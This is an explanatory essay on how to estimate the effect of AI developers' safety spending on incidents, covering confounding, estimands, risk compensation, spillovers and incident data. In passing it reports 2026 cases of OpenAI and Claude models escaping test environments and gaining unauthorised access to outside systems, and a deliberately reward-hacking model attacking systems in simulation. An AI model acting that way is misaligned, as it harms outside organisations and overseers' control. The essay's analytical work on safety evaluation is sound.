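# Estimating the effect of AI safety investment from developers' records when spending responds to risk

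## Why developers' safety spending follows risk

AI developers' safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power they devote to making their systems less likely to cause harm. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Comparing how much each developer spent with how many incidents followed is a misleading way to judge whether safety investment works, because developers tend to spend more when they believe a model is dangerous or when something has just gone wrong. High spending and frequent incidents can then appear together in the records even if all of the spending did some good. Researchers who study policing know this problem well, since a city with rising crime often hires more officers. Most of the methods for dealing with it come from fields other than AI.

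### The summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately paused the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed the workloads one by one before letting them resume. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, which it estimates takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running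 the monitored models.

The disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the day the review began. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

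About 150 of Anthropic's product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. According to Anthropic, these moves were part of a company-wide effort that began in early April, when the security team judged that the company was becoming vulnerable faster than its defences were growing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the moves as part of the company's response to the breaches, but most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, before anyone had found the breaches.

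Suppose an analyst builds a monthly dataset from these accounts. Safety effort jumps in April and again in July and August. The breaches also began in April, but Anthropic learned of them only in July, and the OECD's incident monitor lists the whole series under 1 September (*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026)). Depending on which date the analyst uses, the extra effort comes before, alongside or after the incidents. In each case, effort is high around the time of the incidents, and a naive reader could conclude that it achieved nothing.

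### Causes and coincidences

A causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if one thing had been changed. The effect of a headache tablet is the difference between how a person feels an hour after taking it and how they would have felt without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes. The effect of safety investment is the difference between the incidents a developer had and the incidents it would have had at another level of spending, with the same models and customers over the same months.

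Anthropic makes a claim of this kind when it writes that it suspects its heavy investment in checking training environments may have prevented more severe incidents. It is right to claim no more than a suspicion. To approximate what might have happened without the checks, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests this model attacked outside systems, while none of the ordinary models misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison is informative, but it covers only simulated behaviour after concentrated bad training, and it doesn't show how many real incidents the spring's work prevented.

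Records alone make the comparison harder still, because a third factor can affect both spending and incidents. A fire brigade sends more engines to bigger fires, which also do more damage, so a city's records show damage rising with the number of engines even though the engines don't cause it. This distortion is called confounding. In AI, the third factor is how dangerous the system is. In an invented example, one system would cause 2 incidents per million hours of use at an ordinary level of safety spending, and another would cause 20. The developer recognises that the second is more dangerous and triples safety spending on it, which cuts its rate to 10. The records then show triple the spending alongside five times the incident rate, although the extra spending halved the second system's rate.

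Reverse causation is a separate problem. A survey might well find more past burglaries in homes with burglar alarms, because households often fit an alarm after a break-in. OpenAI's pause in July is another example, since without the Hugging Face incident the company would have had no reason to halt those research runs at that moment.

Economists call spending endogenous when it is correlated with unmeasured causes of incidents, whether through confounding or reverse causation. More data of the same sort makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. A record of a million fires would show the same misleading pattern as a record of a thousand.

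A causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, helps show where the problem arises. Underlying risk is the rate of incidents per unit of exposure (the amount of use during which something could go wrong) that a system would have at a fixed level of safety investment. One arrow runs from underlying risk to incidents, and another to perceived risk, which is the developer's own belief about the danger, formed from tests and monitoring. An arrow runs from perceived risk to spending, and one from spending to incidents represents the effect an analyst wants to estimate. But spending and incidents are also connected because underlying risk influences both, reaching spending through perceived risk. A plain comparison of spending and incidents mixes this connection with the effect of spending.

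The diagram needs another box for the detection rate, which is the share of incidents that people notice and record. Safety spending raises this rate because some of it pays for monitoring. For example, Anthropic's three incidents might not have entered any database without the July review, because the two affected organisations that the company managed to reach had noticed nothing. In this case, safety effort increased the number of recorded incidents. Another arrow runs from recorded incidents back to perceived risk, which affects later spending. In July 2026 an incident at one company had this effect on another, when OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic's search.

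Safety spending can even produce an entry by itself. The OECD monitor lists Anthropic's recruitment of 32 safety and security specialists as an "AI Hazard" because the hiring pointed to a credible future harm (*Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026)). Industry-wide totals have the same weakness. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and describes them as severe underestimates. Wider use, more dangerous systems and closer monitoring could each account for part of the rise, and spending and incidents will rise together for any developer whose safety budget grew over those years.

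### What makes effort respond, and what holds it back

An accident is expensive for the developer responsible for it. OpenAI reports that tighter security in its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that foresees such costs has a reason to spend on safety beforehand. Customers may also leave after a publicised failure, so *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of competing AI providers, focuses on harms that reduce the responsible provider's market share. Some customers pay for safety themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which both a provider and the firms that build on its model pay for safety training. If the market works this way, a developer's own accounts leave out part of total safety spending.

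Internal safety frameworks tie effort to risk more directly. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development, and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The extra effort followed a capability test, and company policy creates confounding here because the systems that score as most dangerous receive the most protection. OpenAI gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its August measures, so its explanation does not isolate one cause. Expectations can have the same effect as test results. In its *Frontier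 Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic plans more work on security, safeguards and alignment because it expects capabilities to improve rapidly.

Lawmakers add to the pressure. An article on the website of US Representative Lieu's office reports that American lawmakers called for measures against AI risks after the summer's incidents, and discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. A developer that expects a new law may well spend on safety in advance.

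Competition, by contrast, pushes safety spending down. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and each puts a smaller share into safety as more firms enter the race. The model also implies that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower induces its rivals to slow down, so one developer's safety effort depends on what the others do. Anthropic's conduct is broadly consistent with the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Its argument concerned the position of a single developer that pauses.

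Companies can also interpret similar events differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The article also notes that both companies were preparing for stock market listings.

Competition is a second source of confounding. A developer rushing to keep up with competitors may both spend less on safety and release riskier systems, so low spending would go with many incidents for reasons that have little to do with the spending's effect. This would make safety investment look more effective than it is, whereas spending more in response to perceived risk makes it look less effective.

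### An experiment on racing and risk

All of this assumes that people in a race become more careful when the danger to themselves grows. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this assumption with pairs of online participants who played rival companies. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by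 a maximum the researchers set.

Before collecting data, the researchers committed to comparing a maximum risk of 60% with one of 90%, and they predicted more Safe choices at 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Unsafe can each expect to earn about 27 units when the maximum is 60% and about 7 when it is 90%, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. Yet the 105 players in the 60% group chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time, and the 136 players in the 90% group chose it 56.4% of the time. The players' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a set of gambles, did not predict their choices either.

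A group of 97 players with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. This is weak evidence of a response to risk, because the researchers added the group after seeing the earlier results and ran it on later dates. South Africans made up 69% of the group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.049), and it is no longer significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

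The opponent's last move mattered more. In one exploratory regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the model the researchers had specified in advance, the association is weaker and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading it as cause and effect, because every move depends on the whole history of moves before it. Endogeneity therefore arises even in an experiment when the analysis relies on what the players chose rather than what the researchers assigned.

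It is doubtful how far these results apply to companies. The players were individuals competing for a few pounds, they could see their exact risk on the screen, and a setback hurt nobody else. The study was also too small to detect a very small difference between 60% and 90%. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that effort closely tracks danger just because the private stakes are high. If spending barely responded to risk, this confounding would be mild and the plain comparison less misleading. The company accounts from 2026 suggest a strong response, but they are the companies' own explanations of their conduct, published under public scrutiny.

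### Why the size of the effect matters

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that wants to make two promises about a leading AI developer. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is that no stage of development will arrive more than a set number of months late, in case a rival overtakes the developer. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, but Gan writes, "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard."

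The dependence follows from a short calculation. In Gan's scenario the most capable model would, without any protection, carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all of the developer's computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan uses as a reference, which gives a minimum of 17.2 months. In symbols, the minimum time is

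ln(*h*/*c*) ÷ (*a* × *m*),

where *h* is the unprotected hazard, *c* the ceiling, *a* the productivity relative to the reference, and *m* the fastest possible monthly growth of protection at the reference (0.236 in the scenario). Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. If *a* is below 0.57, which is 17.2 divided by 30, the time runs out and no rule can keep both promises. From 0.69 upwards at least one policy can: the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its normal path a year late, with its spare computing power still going to safety. Between 0.57 and 0.69 the answer is open.

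Misestimating productivity by a factor of two would therefore be serious. The regulator can keep both promises at the reference productivity, at a cost of about 4% of the value of five years of customer services, but cannot keep both if productivity is half the reference level.

These magnitudes are judgments, as Gan stresses. They come from the AI Futures Project, whose worked example puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed. At the reference productivity, a month of safety research at its usual share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose this figure so that the model would reproduce the group's view that independent risk assessment combined with a cap could bring the 75% down to about 40%. The logic of the calculation holds for other inputs, but the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are specific to this scenario.

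A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no estimate of the effect from developers' records, though companies may hold unpublished ones. Theoretical work relies on assumed effects instead. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, for instance, uses a simulation formula under which a provider that devotes a fifth of its portfolio to safety has 0.7 times the incident probability of one that devotes nothing. Safety spending is also hard to measure. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) observes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, and cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool".

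Even a sound estimate from incident records would not be the number in Gan's formula, because developers' records contain breaches, misuse and near misses, but no loss of control on the scale Gan has in mind. To use the estimate in the formula, an analyst has to assume that whatever reduces ordinary incidents reduces catastrophic ones in similar proportion. The analyst cannot test that assumption with the records.

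## Deciding which effect to estimate

Suppose a developer doubles its safety budget, and an analyst wants to know what difference the extra money made. There are several correct answers. The money may have little effect this year but a larger one over the next five, and it may achieve less than the same amount did when the budget was small. If the developer responds by releasing models faster, incidents will fall by less than its engineers expected. Statisticians call the exact effect to be estimated the estimand. Defining it means specifying the change in spending, the outcome, the developers and the time period. An analyst who doesn't define the estimand can still run a regression, but it may estimate an effect that nobody wanted to know.

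### A year's spending or the accumulated stock

Some safety spending protects only while it continues. A monitoring system stops catching misbehaviour when the developer stops running it. Research protects for longer, because a team that has learned how to find faults in a training environment can use the method in later years. The protection then comes from knowledge built up over years of spending.

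*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers racing for commercial leadership and treats safety research as a stock of this kind. In the model, each year's research lowers the hazard of catastrophe at every later stage of development, so comparing a year's spending with that year's incidents would miss much of the benefit. Gan assumes that the knowledge never goes out of date, which is doubtful for some kinds of work, such as filters built to stop last year's attacks.

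Economists estimate a country's stock of machinery by adding up past investment and subtracting wear. The same bookkeeping works for safety spending:

*K*(*t*) = (1 − *δ*) × *K*(*t* − 1) + *I*(*t* − *d*),

where *K* is the stock, *I* the spending in a year, *δ* the fraction of old knowledge that goes out of date each year, and *d* the number of years before spending starts to protect. Imagine two developers that each spend $100 million this year, one for the fifth year running and the other for the first time. Their spending this year is identical. With *δ* at 20% and no delay, their stocks are $336 million and $100 million. With a delay of one year, they are $295 million and nothing. The analyst has to assume values for *δ* and *d*, and should show how the results change with them.

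Delays also affect how long to watch for an effect. In *A trial emulation approach for policy evaluations with group-level longitudinal data*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Stuart (2020) studied the stay-at-home orders that American states issued early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They expected confirmed cases to respond gradually, because people develop symptoms and get tested some time after infection, so they estimated the effect for each period after an order as well as the average across the whole time.

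### All spending or the next dollar

The average effect of safety spending is the difference between incidents at the present budget and incidents with no budget, divided by the amount spent. The marginal effect is the change in incidents that a little more spending would cause. A company planning next year's budget needs the marginal effect, which can differ widely from the average.

In Gan's model, half of the usual rate of safety learning requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. The usual share is 5%, so each of those five percentage points contributes, on average, 10% of the usual rate of learning. A sixth point would add only 4.8%, so using the average to predict its benefit would overstate it by a factor of about two. The square root is an assumption, and returns need not diminish everywhere.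 For example, a security measure with one remaining gap may protect very little until somebody pays to close the gap.

Records rarely support an estimate of the average effect, because every leading developer spends something on safety, which leaves none with zero spending for comparison. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) identifies a separate problem with estimating the marginal effect by comparing large budgets with small ones. The developers with large budgets may get more out of any budget. Suppose one developer spends $100 million and prevents eight incidents, while another spends $50 million and prevents three. The comparison suggests that an extra $50 million prevents five. But if the first developer has better engineers and would have prevented six incidents with $50 million, its second $50 million prevented only two.

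A single regression coefficient can blur the distinction further. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows that when affected units receive different doses, the usual coefficient is a weighted average of two quantities: the gap between affected and not-yet-affected units, divided by the average dose, and the slope of the outcome on the dose among affected units alone. In Yu's application to hydraulic fracturing, the coefficient mainly reflected the gap. But the gap existed before drilling began, which casts doubt on whether drilling caused it. The slope passed the same check. Yu reports the two quantities separately, and an analyst of safety budgets would benefit from doing the same.

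### Development speed: fixed or free to change

A developer whose models become safer can keep the lower risk, or it can use some of the improvement to move faster. The effect of safety investment on risk at a fixed development speed shows whether the safety work is technically effective. The total effect also includes the effect of any change in speed that the safety work causes, and is usually what a regulator cares about.

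Gan's racing model shows how much the effects can differ. Three developers compete for a commercial prize, and each chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, which makes models more powerful. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but each considers only the part of the danger that its own speed adds. At first, they put 50% into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the developers choose again.

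| Productivity of safety research | Risk if speed stays the same | New share for capability research | Risk after developers speed up | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the baseline | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95.0% | 44.0% | 29% |

In the first row, the effect at fixed speed is a 12-percentage-point reduction in risk, and the total effect is a reduction of about 9 points. Faster racing offsets between 26% and 34% of the reduction at fixed speed, but safety research still reduces risk in every case.

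These figures come from a calibrated model, and nobody has measured such an offset in real developers. Gan set the strength of competition so that developers would choose 50% at first, and the 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment. In the model, developers also know the hazard and respond to it exactly. The online players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment showed no clear response to higher risk, and the offset would be very small if developers behaved like them.

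The total effect also depends on where the resources come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan points out that taking computing power from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, whereas taking it from capability research delays them. Two developers could therefore increase safety research by the same amount and get different results.

Economists call the wider phenomenon risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers of safer cars drove more dangerously. In principle it can cancel a safety gain entirely, or even reverse it. Let *S* be the amount of safety work that outsiders do for a developer, and *C* how far the developer pushes its capabilities, measured by the benefit to itself. Suppose that the developer avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−*C*/*S*), and that it receives *C* + *k* if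 it avoids catastrophe and nothing otherwise, where *k* is the value it places on carrying on without the new system. If *S* is larger than *k*, the developer does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then e^(−1 + *k*/*S*). If *k* is zero, this chance is 37% however much safety work anyone does. If *k* is 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 lowers the chance from 61% to 47%, because the work makes a riskier system worth building.

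That result depends on there always being more capability to gain. A developer cannot speed up in response to safety work if it is already moving as fast as its money and technology allow, and it has no reason to if worries about safety were not holding it back. In either case, further safety work makes it safer without an offsetting increase in speed. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 suggest that such worries do sometimes hold it back. Developers also take time to speed up, so a study that ends after a few months may come close to estimating the effect at fixed speed, even if the analyst wanted the total effect. And developers respond to the safety they believe they have, so safety work they overrate could raise the risk.

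A related response is crowding out, in which others reduce their own safety effort. If a government pays for safety research, a developer may cut its budget for the same work. An analyst who wants the effect of the government's money has to count that cut as part of it.

Adding development speed to a regression gives the effect at fixed speed only if the analyst also accounts for whatever else affects both speed and incidents. Speed is partly a consequence of the spending, and Ben-Michael and colleagues warn that adjusting for something measured after a policy starts can cause as much bias as confounding. Speed can also affect safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability and draws people away from it.

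### Research that protects rivals

Suppose two developers each have 10 incidents per million hours of use. One invents a safeguard that lowers its rate to 6 and publishes the method. Its rival copies part of the safeguard and lowers its own rate to 8. Comparing the two developers gives an estimate of 2 incidents prevented per million hours, but the research prevented 4 at the developer that paid for it and 2 at the rival. If the rival had copied the whole safeguard, the comparison would have shown no benefit.

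Effects that reach other developers in this way are called spillovers, and they can also be harmful. Attackers who find one company's model well defended may turn to a competitor's, which would make the first company's spending look more useful to the public than it was. Spillovers can also occur through competition. When one developer in Gan's model cuts capability research almost to zero, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, which lowers the danger from their systems too.

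Ben-Michael and colleagues note that nearly all the standard tools for evaluating policies assume that outcomes in one place depend only on that place's policy. Infected travellers broke this assumption in the pandemic, and some researchers used data on travel and social networks to model the links between states. A similar model for AI would need a record of which developers adopt one another's methods. Without it, an analyst can estimate how a developer's spending affects that developer if its rivals' spending doesn't change, and state that the benefit to everyone may be larger or smaller. Treating the whole industry as one unit would include the spillovers between developers, but would leave no other group to compare it with.

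Nobody appears to have measured the size of spillovers between AI developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that leading companies collaborate on safety research. Such collaboration would probably increase spillovers, which would make comparisons between those companies less informative.

### From common incidents to catastrophes

Suppose an analyst has four years of records from ten developers, with no catastrophes. Of the 40 developer-years, 20 had high safety spending and 20 had low. If the developer-years are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk of catastrophe runs from zero to about 14% in both groups. The records would look the same whether the high spenders were far safer than the low spenders or no safer.

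There are enough common incidents to study, but their causes may differ from those of rare ones. Suppose 99 of every 100 incidents are misuse by customers and one is a model evading its developer's control. If better filters on customers' requests halve the misuse but don't affect the evasion, total incidents fall by almost 50% while the risk of losing control of a model stays the same.

The systems in the records may also differ from the ones people fear. Gan's calibration puts three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which developers moving at full speed cross in the last 3 months of an 18-month period. If that is roughly right, most of the available data will come from before the most dangerous stage. Gan assumes that a given stock of knowledge reduces the hazard by the same proportion at every stage.

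Choosing the outcome carefully narrows the gap between recorded incidents and catastrophe. A model's unauthorised access to outside systems, as in the breaches of 2026, is more like a loss of control than an offensive chatbot reply is. Inferring the risk of catastrophe from such breaches still requires an argument about how each would happen.

### Writing down the experiment

A practical way to settle these choices is to describe the experiment you would run if you could. *The Ideal Trial* (Moreno-Betancur, Wijesuriya and Carlin, 2026) explains that specifying a perfect hypothetical experiment is equivalent to defining the estimand mathematically. *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* (Hernán and Robins, 2016) sets out target trial emulation for medical research. This method starts from an experiment that the available data could plausibly imitate, then matches each element of that experiment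 to the records.

The description has to be specific. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, ask researchers to describe the treatments in enough detail for someone to carry them out, and "spend more on safety" would not pass. An invented example for AI developers might look like this:

| Element | The experiment | The match in the records |
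|---|---|---|
| Eligible developers | Sell a model that can run code, and spent under 6% of their development budget on safety in each of the last four quarters | The same rule, for developers with four quarters of complete accounts |
| Spending levels compared | Raise safety spending to at least 10% within three months and keep it there, or stay below 6%; development speed is free to change | What each developer's accounts show it did |
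| Assignment | A coin toss | Adjustment for what each developer knew about its risk at the start |
| Starting date | The day of the coin toss | The first day of a quarter in which the developer is eligible, for both groups |
| Follow-up | 24 months, or until the developer closes | The same, or until its records end |
| Outcome | Unauthorised access by a model to a computer system, per million hours of use by AI agents; outside auditors search all logs in the same way | Recorded incidents of this type, by the date they happened |
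| Contrast | Ratio and difference of the two incident rates if developers keep to their spending level, for each year separately | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the groups, allowing for developers that abandon their level | The same, with adjustment for risk at the start and afterwards |

Under the choices in the table, the analyst estimates the total effect of a large increase in spending on one kind of incident at the developer that does the spending. This estimate combines different activities, since one developer might reach 10% by hiring security staff and another by funding research. Ben-Michael and colleagues accepted a similar compromise when they grouped stay-at-home orders with different rules. The result is an average over the different versions, which can be hard to interpret.

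The procedure is valuable largely because it starts following both groups on the day they become eligible. Suppose an analyst instead defined high spenders as developers that had kept safety spending at 10% for two full years. A developer that raised its spending, suffered a disastrous breach in the sixth month and closed would never qualify. The high spenders would then look safe because the definition excluded such failures. A developer can be eligible in several quarters, and Hernán and Robins allow for that by starting a new trial in each one and correcting for counting the same developer more than once.

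Because developers have three months to raise their budgets, one that does so in the third month fits either group until then. Hernán and Robins suggest entering a copy of the developer in both groups and removing the low-spending copy when its spending rises. A breach in the second month then counts in both groups. Counting it only in the low-spending group would bias the comparison towards high spending from the outset. Removing copies requires a further adjustment, because the developers that raise their budgets may be the ones facing more risk.

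Analysts can line developers up by calendar quarter or by time since a model reached a given capability level. Calendar quarters suit events that affect everyone on the same day, such as a new law, while time since a capability level may give a fairer match on underlying risk. The choice can change the order of the cases. For example, California was among the first states to issue a stay-at-home order by date, but relatively late when Ben-Michael and colleagues counted from each state's tenth confirmed case.

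The contrast also depends on whether the data record pledges or actual investment. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI. A study of such announcements estimates the effect of making a pledge, whether or not the company keeps it. Medical researchers call the effect of being assigned a treatment the intention-to-treat effect, and the effect of following it the per-protocol effect. The example in the table concerns the per-protocol effect.

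None of this replaces actual random assignment. Hernán and Robins make clear that the emulation of random assignment fails if the records leave out what a developer knew about its risk when it set its budget. They add that confounding may be especially serious when a study compares a treatment with no treatment rather than with another active treatment. For AI developers, comparing two ways of spending an enlarged safety budget, such as monitoring and alignment research, might therefore be more trustworthy than comparing a larger budget with an unchanged one, though it would answer a narrower question.

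## Assembling the records and checking that they can answer

To estimate the effect of safety spending, an analyst needs each developer's quarterly safety spending, incidents, and exposure, along with some measure of how hard anyone looked for incidents that quarter. Outsiders can get only fragments of this data today. A developer's own staff could get more of it, but even they would face difficult choices about what to count.

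### What developers disclose about spending

Company accounts are the natural place to start. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic publicly filed an S-1, the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public. It reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). These totals do not show safety spending separately. An earlier draft of the filing did not disclose Anthropic's spending on safety research, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports. One likely reason is that Anthropic assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", as Gan quotes from the public version.

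Gan uses the filing to estimate how much of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of that spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more in 2026 covers research, model development, internal use and free users, with safety work somewhere within those categories.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers share how they allocate computing power, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation for the week of 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development that week went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The share doubles to about 12% when the denominator is limited to research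 driven by AI. Gan adds that the 6% relies on best-effort labels.

The 6% would equal about $390 million for the first half of 2026 if all the computing spending that Anthropic didn't use to serve paying customers, about $6.5 billion, had gone to research. The true figure could be far from this because the $6.5 billion includes spending on free users, the 73% used to calculate it is a minimum, and the sample week came after the half-year ended.

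Safety's share of spending and its dollar amount can also change at different rates. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2026, as Gan reports. A developer with that growth and a constant safety share would have quadrupled its safety spending. The share describes the developer's priorities, while the dollar amount is closer to the resources its safety teams had. An analyst should choose between them when defining the estimand, before seeing which gives the stronger result.

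Measures of computing power also miss much of the work people do. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes researchers' time among the quantities it proposes to track. Total headcount is too coarse to show changes in what staff work on. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's blog commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That spring, the company had moved about 150 product engineers, equal to about 3% of that number, to security, reliability and privacy work, which would have changed neither the headcount nor the payroll. To see such a change, an analyst needs dated records of who worked on what.

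Comparisons between developers are even harder, because developers have no standard method for measuring any of this. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing expenditure into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these figures also do not isolate safety. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for independent auditors but, as Gan points out, sets no amount of computing power for safety research. Unless auditors agree on common definitions, one company might report 6% and another 10% for the same effort.

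### Work that serves both safety and capability

Even perfect accounts would leave it unclear which spending counts as safety spending, because training a model to do what its user intends can prevent accidents and also makes the model more useful and capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly scores on common safety tests correlate with general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests into one capability score per model, using the weighted combination that varied most across models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the scores on each safety test.

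Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so both alignment measures behaved much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

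This correlation matters to an analyst who has no spending figures and is considering safety scores instead. If the analyst uses the scores to measure safety effort, a developer that trains a larger model will appear to have made more effort. Larger models can do more, so they may also cause more incidents, and safety effort would then look harmful. If the analyst uses the scores as the outcome, ordinary capability gains will look like the result of safety spending. The 2024 study covers models that are now old, and Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety test good. They recommend that future safety benchmarks report the correlation.

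Developers' accounts have since shown the same difficulty. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, for its sample week, Anthropic counted computing power as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. This rule is cautious, but it can mislead when the mix of work changes. For example, a developer might devote 6% of its research computing to safety alone and another 6% to work that serves both equally. If it moved 2 percentage points from the first category to the second, its reported safety share would fall from 6% to 4%, although its models might be just as well protected.

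The distinction matters in Gan's model, where a regulator must fix a rule for dividing computing power before knowing how safety research works. In one version, the regulator's rule leaves the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Learning whether safety work also advances capability removes that gap, but learning whether safety research is weakly productive does not reduce it. This result depends on which technologies Gan considered. A practical response is to record dual-purpose work in its own column and run the analysis with and without that work.

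### Where incident records come from

Most public records of AI incidents come from the news. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). Its definition of an incident includes alleged harm and near harm. The OECD's monitor draws on reputable news media, and the OECD's definition requires actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The monitor lists potential dangers separately as hazards. A near miss can therefore be an incident in one source and a hazard in the other, so an analyst who combines them has to reclassify the entries.

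Both sources favour sudden, dramatic events that reporters cover in English, and miss slow or diffuse harm, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The number of entries can also be a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The number of matching entries rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, three of which were reports of deliberate safety tests. But some of the 2025 entries described large numbers of people at once, so the estimated number of conversations rose at least five thousandfold, from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

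An analyst should therefore decide, before looking at the results, whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. Counting each underlying fault once, and recording separately how many people it affected, keeps a single announcement from dominating the data.

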